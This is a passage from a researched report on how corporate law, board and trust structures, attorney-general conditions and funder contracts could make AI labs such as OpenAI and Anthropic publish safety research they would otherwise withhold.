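Stockholders who own enough stock must also meet other conditions. A suit over a withheld paper would probably be a derivative action, in which stockholders sue on the company's behalf. They would normally have to ask the board to act first, or show why asking would be futile. Under § 327 of the same code, they must also have owned stock at the time of the decision they object to, so somebody who learns about a withheld paper can't buy shares and then sue over it. For the same reason, investors who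 bought Anthropic's stock on its first day of trading would struggle to challenge a decision from the month before.

A stock market listing may do more for openness through investors' questions than through lawsuits. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, who expects Anthropic to release much more information as a public company, partly because it will want investors' trust. But investors mostly ask about what affects the share price. They may press Anthropic about a safety failure that could lead to lawsuits but not about a method that would mainly help other labs.

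### Whether the stated purposes cover publishing

Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation stated its public benefit as developing AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions, up to 2024, changed this to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to Willison (2026), a software developer who compared copies obtained from the state. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described the purpose in nearly the same words shortly before the listing. Neither wording mentions research or publication.

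OpenAI Group's certificate states its mission in an article headed "Public Benefit". OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires this mission to be identical to the nonprofit's. Not For Private Gain (2026) summarises the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and that summary doesn't mention publishing.

OpenAI's legal purpose was once closer to a promise of openness. An article from The Fletcher School at Tufts University describes the nonprofit's original aim as benefiting society by making its findings public and royalty-free. OpenAI's certificate of December 2015 was more hedged, saying only that OpenAI would seek to make its technology open source "when applicable". Whoever decided what was applicable could follow that wording without releasing anything. Putting a commitment to openness in a legal document isn't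 enough if the wording is this loose.

Suppose Anthropic finishes a study showing that a widely used safeguard fails, and withholds it because the result would help competitors. Stockholders who together own $2 million in shares find out and sue, arguing that a company can't develop AI responsibly while hiding such a failure.

Stockholders challenging a decision to withhold a paper would first have to connect that decision to the board. A research manager or a lawyer usually decides whether a paper goes out, and the directors may never hear of it. The stockholders could argue that the directors should have supervised publication, but it would be hard to show that a purpose as broad as Anthropic's requires directors to review individual papers.

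If the board made the decision, the stockholders would have to show that it fell outside the very wide range that § 365 allows. Anthropic could answer that responsible development includes keeping information about weaknesses from attackers. It could also argue that it needs revenue to stay at the frontier, where it can influence how other companies behave. A reasonable person could accept either argument. A judge could not use the purpose of benefiting humanity to decide whether a finding should be published, because either publishing or withholding it could be said to serve that purpose.

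The stockholders would have a better case if the directors had voted without reading the study, or if one of them had a personal stake in a deal that the study threatened. The directors would then lose the protection that § 365 gives to informed and disinterested decisions. The stockholders would still have to prove that the board had failed to balance the interests. Even if they did, a judge might only order the directors to reconsider, and the directors could do so properly and still withhold the study.

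OpenAI's certificate supports a claim somewhat better. As a condition of the restructuring, its directors must decide safety and security issues by considering only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. If withholding a safety paper counts as such an issue, the directors couldn't defend it by arguing that publication would reduce sales. But OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026. The company could treat publishing a paper as a communications matter, even if it treats releasing a dangerous model as a safety issue.

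Stockholders appear never to have won a reported case under § 367. This is weak evidence about how a judge would treat a strong claim, because few people have been able to bring one. The $2 million route is open only to stockholders of listed PBCs, of which there are few. Ortutay names Warby Parker, Lemonade and Veeva, all much smaller than Anthropic. Most people who own 2% of a company also want it to make money. Until judges have decided some cases, a board can't be sure how much attention it must pay to its public benefit, though the wording of § 365 suggests that the minimum is low.

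### Writing a duty to publish into a certificate

A specific duty would avoid much of the argument about what a purpose means. Not For Private Gain noted that the OpenAI Charter's promise to assist a rival close to building AGI would be legally binding only if OpenAI put it in its certificate, which it had not done. The same applies to the Charter's sentence about publishing. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for OpenAI to define safety and benefit to humanity in its certificate, which would make those commitments public and durable.

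The mildest way to write a publication commitment into the charter is to name publication as a public benefit. A company might add "the prompt publication of research on the safety of AI systems" to its stated purpose. It could then no longer tell stockholders that publishing has nothing to do with its mission. But directors would only have to balance publication against profit, so they could withhold a paper whose release would reduce profit, as long as they had considered the benefit of releasing it.

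A stronger version would require publication instead of letting directors weigh it against other interests. The certificate could contain a duty like the one in the redrafted Charter clause, with a fixed deadline and an exception only for dangerous findings. Delaware allows a certificate to limit the powers of a company and its directors, and OpenAI's rule about safety decisions shows that a very large AI company can accept such a limit. A board that ignored this duty would violate the certificate, and couldn't defend itself by showing that it had weighed the costs.

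The wording of § 367 suggests a further advantage of a fixed duty to publish. The section's minimum shareholding applies to suits that enforce the balancing requirement, which is separate from such a duty. Stockholders in an ordinary corporation don't need a minimum holding to bring a derivative suit, according to a text on H2O, an online platform for law casebooks. Someone with a single share might therefore be able to enforce the duty, even at an unlisted company. No court seems to have tested this reading, and a company could prevent suits by such small stockholders by writing its own threshold into the clause.

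Companies would have good reason to worry about such a clause. A rival could buy a few shares and sue over every delay, hoping to learn what the company was working on. A definition of "safety study" written in 2026 might also cover half of the company's product research by 2030. Requiring plaintiffs to hold a minimum amount of stock, perhaps $100,000, and giving the company a short period to correct a breach would reduce these problems while still allowing shareholders who aren't extremely rich to sue.

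The company could also use its certificate to make breaches easier to detect. Section 366 lets it promise to issue statements more often, release them publicly, and have an outside body certify its progress. If the clause required a public log of completed studies, the certifier could check it against internal research records, which might do more for openness than the right to sue. The certificate could also make a failure to balance count as a breach of the duty of loyalty, but few people would want to join the board because directors would face greater personal risk.

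### How a company can remove the duty or leave the form

A certificate is harder to change than a web page, but it isn't permanent. Under Delaware's general rules, the board proposes an amendment and the holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it, unless the certificate requires more. An ordinary corporation can become a PBC, or a PBC an ordinary corporation, by the same process.

Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote before a public-benefit corporation could give up its public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers, but the state repealed the two-thirds rule in 2020, and § 363 now deals only with nonprofits. A company that wants the old protection has to put it in its own certificate of incorporation.

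The default would give little protection at Anthropic, where the founders have 50.1% of the votes among ordinary stockholders, according to Ortutay. If that share applied to amendments too, the founders and a willing board could delete a publication clause even if every other ordinary stockholder objected. A two-thirds threshold would require them to win nearly 17 more percentage points of the vote. The company could also require the consent of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees elect some of its directors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's listing documents that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

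If OpenAI put a publication duty in the "Public Benefit" article of its certificate of incorporation, the company would need the nonprofit's written approval to change or remove it, as with any amendment to that article. The nonprofit must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the mission. OpenAI could more easily remove a duty placed elsewhere in the certificate, unless that duty had its own protection.

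A company can give up its benefit-corporation status with little public notice. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI, which Elon Musk founded as a benefit corporation in 2023, had dropped that status by May 2024. xAI was incorporated in Nevada, so Delaware's rules didn't apply, but Nevada benefit corporations also commit to a public benefit. The change was in state records but didn't become widely known for more than a year, so outsiders relying on xAI's legal purpose would have had to keep checking those records to learn of it.

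A publication clause could survive the company's conversion to an ordinary corporation if it were a separate duty and not part of the public-benefit purpose. It would then bind the company until stockholders voted to remove it. Drafters could also carry over the notice period and the protection for studies already under way from the redrafted Charter clause. Stockholders could still repeal the publication clause, but not in time to hide a study that had prompted the repeal.

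### Protection for directors who want to publish

Defenders of the PBC see it mainly as a way to free directors and consider enforcement by outsiders less important. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described the form as purpose-driven. If directors release a valuable safety method, the company may lose sales, and stockholders may accuse them of giving away its property. Directors of a PBC can openly answer that publishing serves the company's stated public benefit. § 365 protects their decision if they were informed and had no conflict of interest.

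Gadinis uses Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to show how a public-benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to control a public forum, they would have had to accept his offer because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. The directors of a public-benefit corporation could have considered the public as well as the price. That freedom would matter if a buyer offered a high price for an AI lab and planned to end its publishing.

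Directors of ordinary companies have less freedom to openly put the public first. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the founders of craigslist, the classified-advertising site, who had adopted a takeover defence to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority stockholder. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company can't adopt a policy that they admit isn't meant to maximise the company's value for stockholders. An ordinary AI company that announced it would publish safety research whatever the cost to its owners might face a similar challenge.

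But except when a company is being sold, directors of an ordinary corporation can do a great deal for the public if they also give a business reason. Publishing helps an AI company recruit scientists and reassure customers, so most boards could justify releasing most papers without being a PBC. PBC status adds the most protection when publishing a paper would hurt the company so much that no plausible business reason could justify it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

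Section 365 equally protects directors who decide to withhold that paper. In the earlier model, the public-benefit form lowers C, the cost of publishing, for directors who fear a stockholder lawsuit, but it adds almost nothing to R, the penalty for withholding. It would therefore help most at a lab whose directors wanted to publish and whose investors were trying to stop them. None of the reported disputes at OpenAI or Google DeepMind fits that description. The researchers blamed managers and company policy, and none described a board that wanted to release a paper but feared its stockholders.

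## Boards, trusts and attorneys general

Directors can't use their legal freedom to publish a paper if nobody tells them it exists. To hold a company to a publication commitment, an overseer must be able to find out what the company has withheld and act on it. Its members also need some protection from removal, because directors whom the chief executive can push out are unlikely to insist on releasing embarrassing work. OpenAI and Anthropic have created unusual bodies to hold them to their missions, while Google DeepMind and Meta answer to more conventional boards.

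### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control of the company. Its directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

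One of the three, Helen Toner, had fallen out with Altman the month before over *Decoding Intentions*, a brief she co-wrote that compared OpenAI's signals about safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. The New York Times reported that Altman told her the brief could harm OpenAI, which US regulators were investigating, and that she defended it as academic work. Toner said in 2024 that Altman then misled other directors to try to force her out. The brief was probably not the main cause of Altman's dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or security.

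OpenAI's board probably has some real power over publication. When employees threatened to resign en masse in 2023, their jobs and a planned sale of their shares were at stake. They would be unlikely to do so because the board had ordered the release of a safety paper, and some would welcome the decision.

The crisis is more worrying for what it suggests about how well informed and independent directors are. Toner said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Directors who hear about a major product that way are unlikely to hear about a shelved paper. If her account of the dispute is right, the chief executive also tried to remove her from the board for publishing something unfavourable.

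### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object when it turned its for-profit arm into a public-benefit corporation in October 2025. Both attached conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's, and OpenAI signed a separate agreement with the California Attorney General. Both sets of conditions give the nonprofit's board the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

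The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings. He receives everything regularly shared with the company's directors and anything else they are given about safety. He is therefore well placed to question what the directors know, but a research manager who refuses permission to publish a paper doesn't normally tell the directors.

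The nonprofit itself has a better way to find out about withheld research. In the California agreement, OpenAI said the company would give the nonprofit access to the company's "advanced research" if the nonprofit reasonably needed it for its mission. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could therefore make a fair argument for getting withheld safety studies. It would not be free to release them, because access must preserve the value of the company's intellectual property.

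Neither set of conditions requires OpenAI to publish research. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and it can require measures to reduce risk. It might argue that publishing a flaw shared by other companies' models is one of those measures, but this would stretch the wording. It could more easily insist on seeing a finding before it approves a model.

The two attorneys general gave the OpenAI Charter more legal weight than a website statement normally has. The California agreement requires OpenAI to publish the Charter, and Delaware's conditions require the company to use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. This may be why the Charter stayed online after Altman published his new principles in April 2026. An attorney general could object if OpenAI took it down or openly ignored it. But enforcing the Charter's forecast about sharing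 safety research would not get a particular paper released.

Two other California conditions are more useful. The company must publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year. Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI must give the office "timely information about its operations". The office could ask at those meetings how many safety papers the company had refused to publish. It may get little technical help in assessing the answers, because OpenAI has to pay for outside experts only when the office is reviewing a major change, such as a new mission or a change of control.

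The California agreement is enforceable in the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end it alone. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom her department identifies as "all of humanity". The public can't sue under public-benefit corporation law, and her role fills part of that gap. According to MLex, the two attorneys general told OpenAI's board before the restructuring that the company had to ensure safe deployment "proactively and transparently", and that their offices would enforce this. But OpenAI has no definite duty to publish research that they could enforce.

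The nonprofit's independence is also in doubt because the two boards overlap heavily. Robert Weissman, a consumer advocate, called the nonprofit's control of the company "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI did not answer questions about how it would protect the nonprofit's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, though the company's compliance officer helps provide it.

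Within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit had to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not serve on the company's board. Seven weeks before that deadline, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Since he was willing to write that on his first day, he might well ask about withheld findings.

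The nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its mission, and OpenAI has changed how it describes that mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the wording in its tax filings. In the filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It dropped this sentence from the filing for 2018, the year of the Charter. In the filing for 2024, it cut the mission to its present one line, without the earlier references to safety and to being free of the need to make money.

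OpenAI says the new words serve the same goal. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, replied that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety if their mission doesn't mention it. The same is true of openness, which OpenAI removed from its mission statement much earlier. Directors' duties follow from the certificate of incorporation rather than a tax filing, but the old sentence would at least have made it awkward for a director to defend secrecy.

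### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave outside trustees with no financial stake in the company the power to choose most of its directors. Their Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven, although one of its choices needs additional approval (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Stockholders elect the other three, and the founders control that vote. The trust can also remove the directors it elects (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

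The trustees have a strong right to information. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, which matches Anthropic's own. The company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees could probably get a list of the safety papers that managers had blocked, because it would be cheap to produce and need not mention customers.

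Trustees have no known power to order Anthropic to publish anything on that list. They would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions. But in 2023 Anthropic described only a right to be notified of actions that could significantly alter the company, and said it did not expect trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions. Refusing to publish one paper would surely be a day-to-day decision, but a general policy of withholding safety research might not be, since Anthropic expected the trust to deal with long-range questions such as catastrophic risk.

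Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees now choose their successors after consulting the company, and they serve renewable one-year terms. Only Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, remains from the original five, who also included Christiano. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the others as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. If so, it would be harder for the trustees to judge whether a manager had blocked a paper because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

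Stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe against the trustees and say the required majority grows over time. Any other amendment needs the trustees' agreement. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the people whose decisions the trustees oversee could also limit the trustees' powers. The company and certain long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce the trust's terms. Morley and colleagues mention no public official who can do so, whereas public officials do have enforcement powers over OpenAI.

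loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained in October that the trust agreement was not public. Nor was a voting agreement that may affect how trustees choose directors. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how large a majority of stockholders would be needed to override the trustees. An overseer whose own rules are secret is in a weak position to demand openness from the company.

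The trust's record up to late 2026 consists mainly of appointments. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. They soon lost that majority when one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to loops. For about five months, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, the trust's appointees held only three of the six filled seats, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

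There is no public sign that the trustees have removed a director, opposed the weakening of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or asked about a withheld paper, though they may have done some of this in private. Their influence could grow, because the founders' special share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

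### Google DeepMind and Meta

Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Google DeepMind, so Alphabet's directors have the final say over the lab. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold slightly more than half of the shareholder votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths of the votes and is chief executive and chair. Directors of either company could ask for a list of papers the company has refused to publish and order their release, but the founders can vote those directors out. Other shareholders can propose that the company report on withheld research, but the founders have enough votes to defeat the proposal by themselves.

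A controlling founder who favours openness can overrule cautious managers immediately, as Zuckerberg's support for releasing model weights showed, but he can change his mind just as quickly. Google has twice avoided a stronger check on its AI work. In 2019 it cancelled an outside ethics council little more than a week after announcing it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had also turned down DeepMind's request for a more independent legal structure.

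Meta has nonetheless promised to follow the rulings of an outside body, its Oversight Board, in appeals over individual posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a separate trust. A similar body could hear appeals from researchers, but releasing a valuable method could hurt Meta's business far more than reinstating a post does. Google and Meta also agreed in the White House accord to have an independent board committee receive safety reports, but those reports do not have to cover refused papers.

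| Overseer | What it can see | What it can order | Who chooses its members | Who can remove them or limit their power | Is publishing research in its remit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Company research that its mission reasonably requires | New company directors | The board itself | The board itself, within the attorneys general's conditions | Not named |
| OpenAI's safety committee | What company directors see, through its chair | A halt to a model's release | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, with notice to California | Not named |
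| The attorneys general | What OpenAI reports, and what they ask for | Nothing directly, but they can go to court | Voters | Voters | Only through the mission and the Charter |
| Anthropic's trust | Information appropriate to its purpose | New directors for four of seven seats | Existing trustees | A large majority of stockholders | Not named |
| Alphabet's and Meta's boards | Anything they ask managers for | Almost anything | Stockholders, mainly the founders | Stockholders, mainly the founders | Only if they choose |

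### A register of withheld papers

These overseers would need a routine way to learn what managers had refused. A company could keep a register of every safety paper it refused, delayed by more than 90 days or altered over the authors' objections. The register should also include projects that managers stopped before work began, as Google's review of sensitive topics allowed them to do.

A manager who refused a paper would record the main reason at the time, choosing from a short list that separated danger to the public from commercial harm, legal risk and poor quality. That would make it harder for the company to substitute a safety reason later. "Poor quality" would be the hardest reason to check, since many papers really are poor, so the register should include any reviews the manager relied on.

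Authors would have the right to appeal to directors or trustees without going through their managers. They would need protection against retaliation, and an exemption from any non-disparagement agreement for what they tell the board. Without these protections, only those about to leave would be likely to appeal.

Finally, the company would publish a count each year. It might report that it had completed 200 safety studies, published 140 within 90 days, delayed 40 and refused 20, citing danger for 12 and commercial harm for eight. Outsiders would learn the total number of studies, and so the share published, without learning what any withheld paper contained. A count would reveal much less to rivals and attackers than the public log in the redrafted Charter clause. The count would also be harder to check, so an auditor would have to search a sample of internal research files for studies missing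 from the register.

No leading AI lab is publicly known to keep such a register, or to publish a count of the papers it has refused to release. Some may keep informal records, which company lawyers would probably prefer because such records are less useful to anyone suing.

### Whether directors would use it

A committee of directors could find the time to referee technical disputes, because it would have to read only the papers under appeal. In the example, managers delayed or refused 60 studies. If authors appealed against a fifth of those decisions and each appeal took a director two hours, the work would come to 24 hours a year. A technical adviser who didn't report to the research managers would make this easier.

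Directors' lack of independence is a more serious problem. Those who own shares, or who owe their seats to a founder, may agree with managers that a paper would do too much commercial damage. In the earlier model of the decision to publish, a complete register raises p, the chance of detection by directors, to 1, but it leaves R, the penalty, unchanged if they do not act.

It is still worth giving boards the means to review withheld research, because hardly anyone else can examine it without a leak or a lawsuit. Researchers seldom know about all of their colleagues' withheld papers, and outside evaluators see only what the company shows them. A director who reads 20 refusals to publish can notice a pattern that no single author could, such as managers citing danger only when a paper would embarrass the company.

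The annual count is the part of the register that depends least on directors' courage, because recruits, journalists and officials could all react to it. Christiano wrote in his statement that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and an audited count would be one such result. California's attorney general could request OpenAI's count at their existing quarterly meeting, without waiting for a new law or for the company to volunteer it.

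## Conditions attached by donors, investors and grant-makers

A funder can ask a lab to promise publication before giving it money, when the lab has most reason to agree. If the lab breaks the promise, the funder may be able to sue, which someone who only read the promise in a blog post usually can't do. The main test so far is *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk argued that his early gifts to OpenAI obliged it to stay open source and nonprofit. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so no court has decided whether OpenAI ever had either obligation to him.

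### Musk's gifts to OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers described these gifts in a ruling on 15 January 2026, available on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

Musk said in sworn testimony before the trial that he had donated on two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation gives the first condition some support, though its wording about open source is hedged. Musk's reply of "Yup" to a 2016 email from Ilya Sutskever about sharing less counts against his claim that he gave the money in return for openness.

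Musk's firmest written condition dates from September 2017, when the founders were arguing over whether to set up a for-profit arm. He emailed that he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until the others made "a firm commitment to stay" with the nonprofit. Sam Altman replied that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Greg Brockman, another founder, also reassured Musk, but wrote in his private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they changed the structure three months later, "then it was a lie".

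Musk had asked for a commitment but accepted expressions of enthusiasm instead. His ultimatum also concerned OpenAI's legal form, not the release of code or research.

### Why the claim went to trial

Musk's main claim was for breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is property that the recipient is legally bound to use for a stated charitable purpose. To create one in California, a donor must show an intention to do so, hand over property and have a charitable purpose. OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to reject the claim without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing to sue and that he had never given the money for a specific purpose.

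California once let only its attorney general enforce a charitable trust. In 1964 the state's supreme court extended the right to people with a "sufficient special interest", partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a court allowed a donor to sue over a gift to a university. The current edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of trust law that judges often follow, lists donors among those who may sue. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Musk had standing both as a donor and because of his special interest in how OpenAI used the money.

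Musk did not donate to OpenAI directly. He first gave through YC.org, a charity that received money for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gives money irrevocably, takes an immediate tax deduction, and later recommends which charities should receive the money. OpenAI argued that Musk gave up his legal interest in the money when he donated it, and cited a case in which a donor had lost a challenge to his fund's fees. Gonzalez Rogers thought that case was different because Musk was complaining about what the final recipient did with gifts he had recommended. She wrote that if using an intermediary always defeated a donor's claim, many charitable trusts would become harder to enforce.

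The argument about purpose was closer. A gift for an institution's general purposes doesn't create a trust, but a gift for medical research does, even if the recipient is a research hospital that would have done such research anyway. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were general. Gonzalez Rogers replied that a purpose can be specific even if it matches what the charity already does. Citing Musk's own testimony, she also found a genuine dispute about whether he had attached his two terms.

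That ruling is of limited help to donors because it established only that Musk's evidence was good enough for a trial, and other courts don't have to follow it. Musk's standing was also still in dispute in late April, when the two sides were arguing over whether OpenAI had "solicited" the donations. Musk said that solicitation gave him a right to sue under a statute, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026).

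Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reports that two weeks of testimony produced no "smoking-gun document, text message, or legal contract". OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that the money came with no strings attached and that Musk therefore had no charitable trust to enforce (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). She called him a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates" (Bloomberg, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, 2026). She overstated her case, because the 2017 email shows that he did make further funding depend on nonprofit status. Her claim is much stronger for the open-source term, which matters more here.

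### A verdict about dates

Four of Musk's original 26 claims were due for trial against OpenAI, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). He dropped the two fraud claims just before the trial (AI Law Wiki, *Musk v. Altman et al*). That left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense).

Musk had filed the suit on 5 August 2024. The time limit was three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Each period could start when he discovered the wrong or should have discovered it. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its limits on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019 and that Musk had known about it. The Ringer (2026) pointed to old tweets, emails and term sheets suggesting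 that he had felt wronged years before the cut-off dates.

In September 2020, when Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, Musk tweeted that this "does seem like the opposite of open". The tweet makes it hard for him to convince a jury that he didn't suspect a breach until 2023.

On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed, but she accepted its verdict as the court's own and dismissed Musk's claims, including one that Microsoft had aided OpenAI's alleged breach, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

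Musk's lawyer Steven Molo called the decision "technical", and he is right that there was no finding on whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust. The verdict is therefore no evidence that donors' conditions are unenforceable. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called the decision "substantive" because it meant that Musk had held his claims back to use against a competitor. Savitt may be right about Musk's motives, since Musk had founded the rival company xAI before he sued.

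Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because when the deadline for suing passed is a question of fact. On 1 July the judge appointed a mediator for Musk's separate antitrust claims and any other claims without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). No appeals court appears to have ruled yet. If one revived the trust claim, Musk would still have to prove that he had attached the terms to his donations.

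### What Musk would have needed in writing

If the two terms had been written down and signed, Musk would have avoided most of the argument about what he and the other founders had understood. But the terms as he described them would still have been a poor way to get research published. "Open source" normally refers to software that anyone may use and change, so OpenAI could have released its code and withheld a study showing that a safeguard failed. The terms also set no deadline for releasing anything.

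Musk asked for up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, for the removal of Altman and Brockman, and for the end of the for-profit structure. None of these remedies would have required OpenAI to publish more research, though a stronger nonprofit might have chosen to.

Time limits for suing are a particular problem for promises of openness, because a lab usually becomes secretive gradually and a funder who waits for enough evidence to sue may run out of time. Fixed publication deadlines would help. If a lab had to publish a report by 30 June and didn't, the funder would know on 1 July that it had a claim, and a later missed report would be a new breach with its own time limit. The two sides could also sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit while they negotiate.

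A condition should also bind whichever organisation ends up with the research. After OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. A promise that bound only the nonprofit would then have applied to an organisation with hardly anything to publish.

### Microsoft's contract for exclusivity

Microsoft obtained much more definite terms than Musk did. In July 2019 it agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI's for-profit arm, about 26 times what Musk gave in total. Under a separate agreement with both the nonprofit and the for-profit arm, it received a one-year exclusive licence to commercialise one of their models. OpenAI could not open-source the model during that year.

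This contract named the parties, the restriction and its duration, and Microsoft had an obvious interest in enforcing it. But it restricted the release of a model, which is different from stopping OpenAI's researchers from writing about it. OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in 2020, the year it licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft. Exclusivity can still discourage publication, because an investor who has paid for a head start will not want a paper that helps rivals catch up.

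In the 2019 agreements, OpenAI also assured Microsoft that the deal would not breach any obligation OpenAI had to others, and it gave similar assurances in 2021 and 2023. If Musk had held a signed publication term, OpenAI would have had to tell Microsoft about it, negotiate an exception or risk giving a false assurance. Even without such a document, Microsoft invested despite having some idea of what donors expected. In 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether the big donors knew about OpenAI's commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had "funded an open effort" so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

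A funder who wants openness should require the lab to show later investors the publication term and to refuse any deal that conflicts with it.

### How research funders write publication terms

Universities have long had sponsors who want to keep results quiet. They usually let a sponsor read a paper before publication and ask for a short delay, but not veto it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, has advised that 30 to 60 days is generally a reasonable delay for filing a patent. Under the British government's Lambert Toolkit of model agreements, a sponsor has a set number of days to object, after which the university can publish if it has received no objection.

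If the grant went to an AI company, the researchers' own employer would be the one wanting to delay publication. The same rule would still help, because the company could no longer stop a paper by leaving it in review indefinitely.

The NIH also requires scientists to make papers from its grants free to read. Since July 2025, they have had to do this by the day a journal publishes the paper; the previous policy allowed a delay of up to 12 months. But the rule covers only papers that a journal has accepted, so a scientist who never submits a disappointing result doesn't break it. A company could use the same gap to keep a study private. A grant to an AI lab should therefore require a full report on the funded study, whether or not a journal accepts it.

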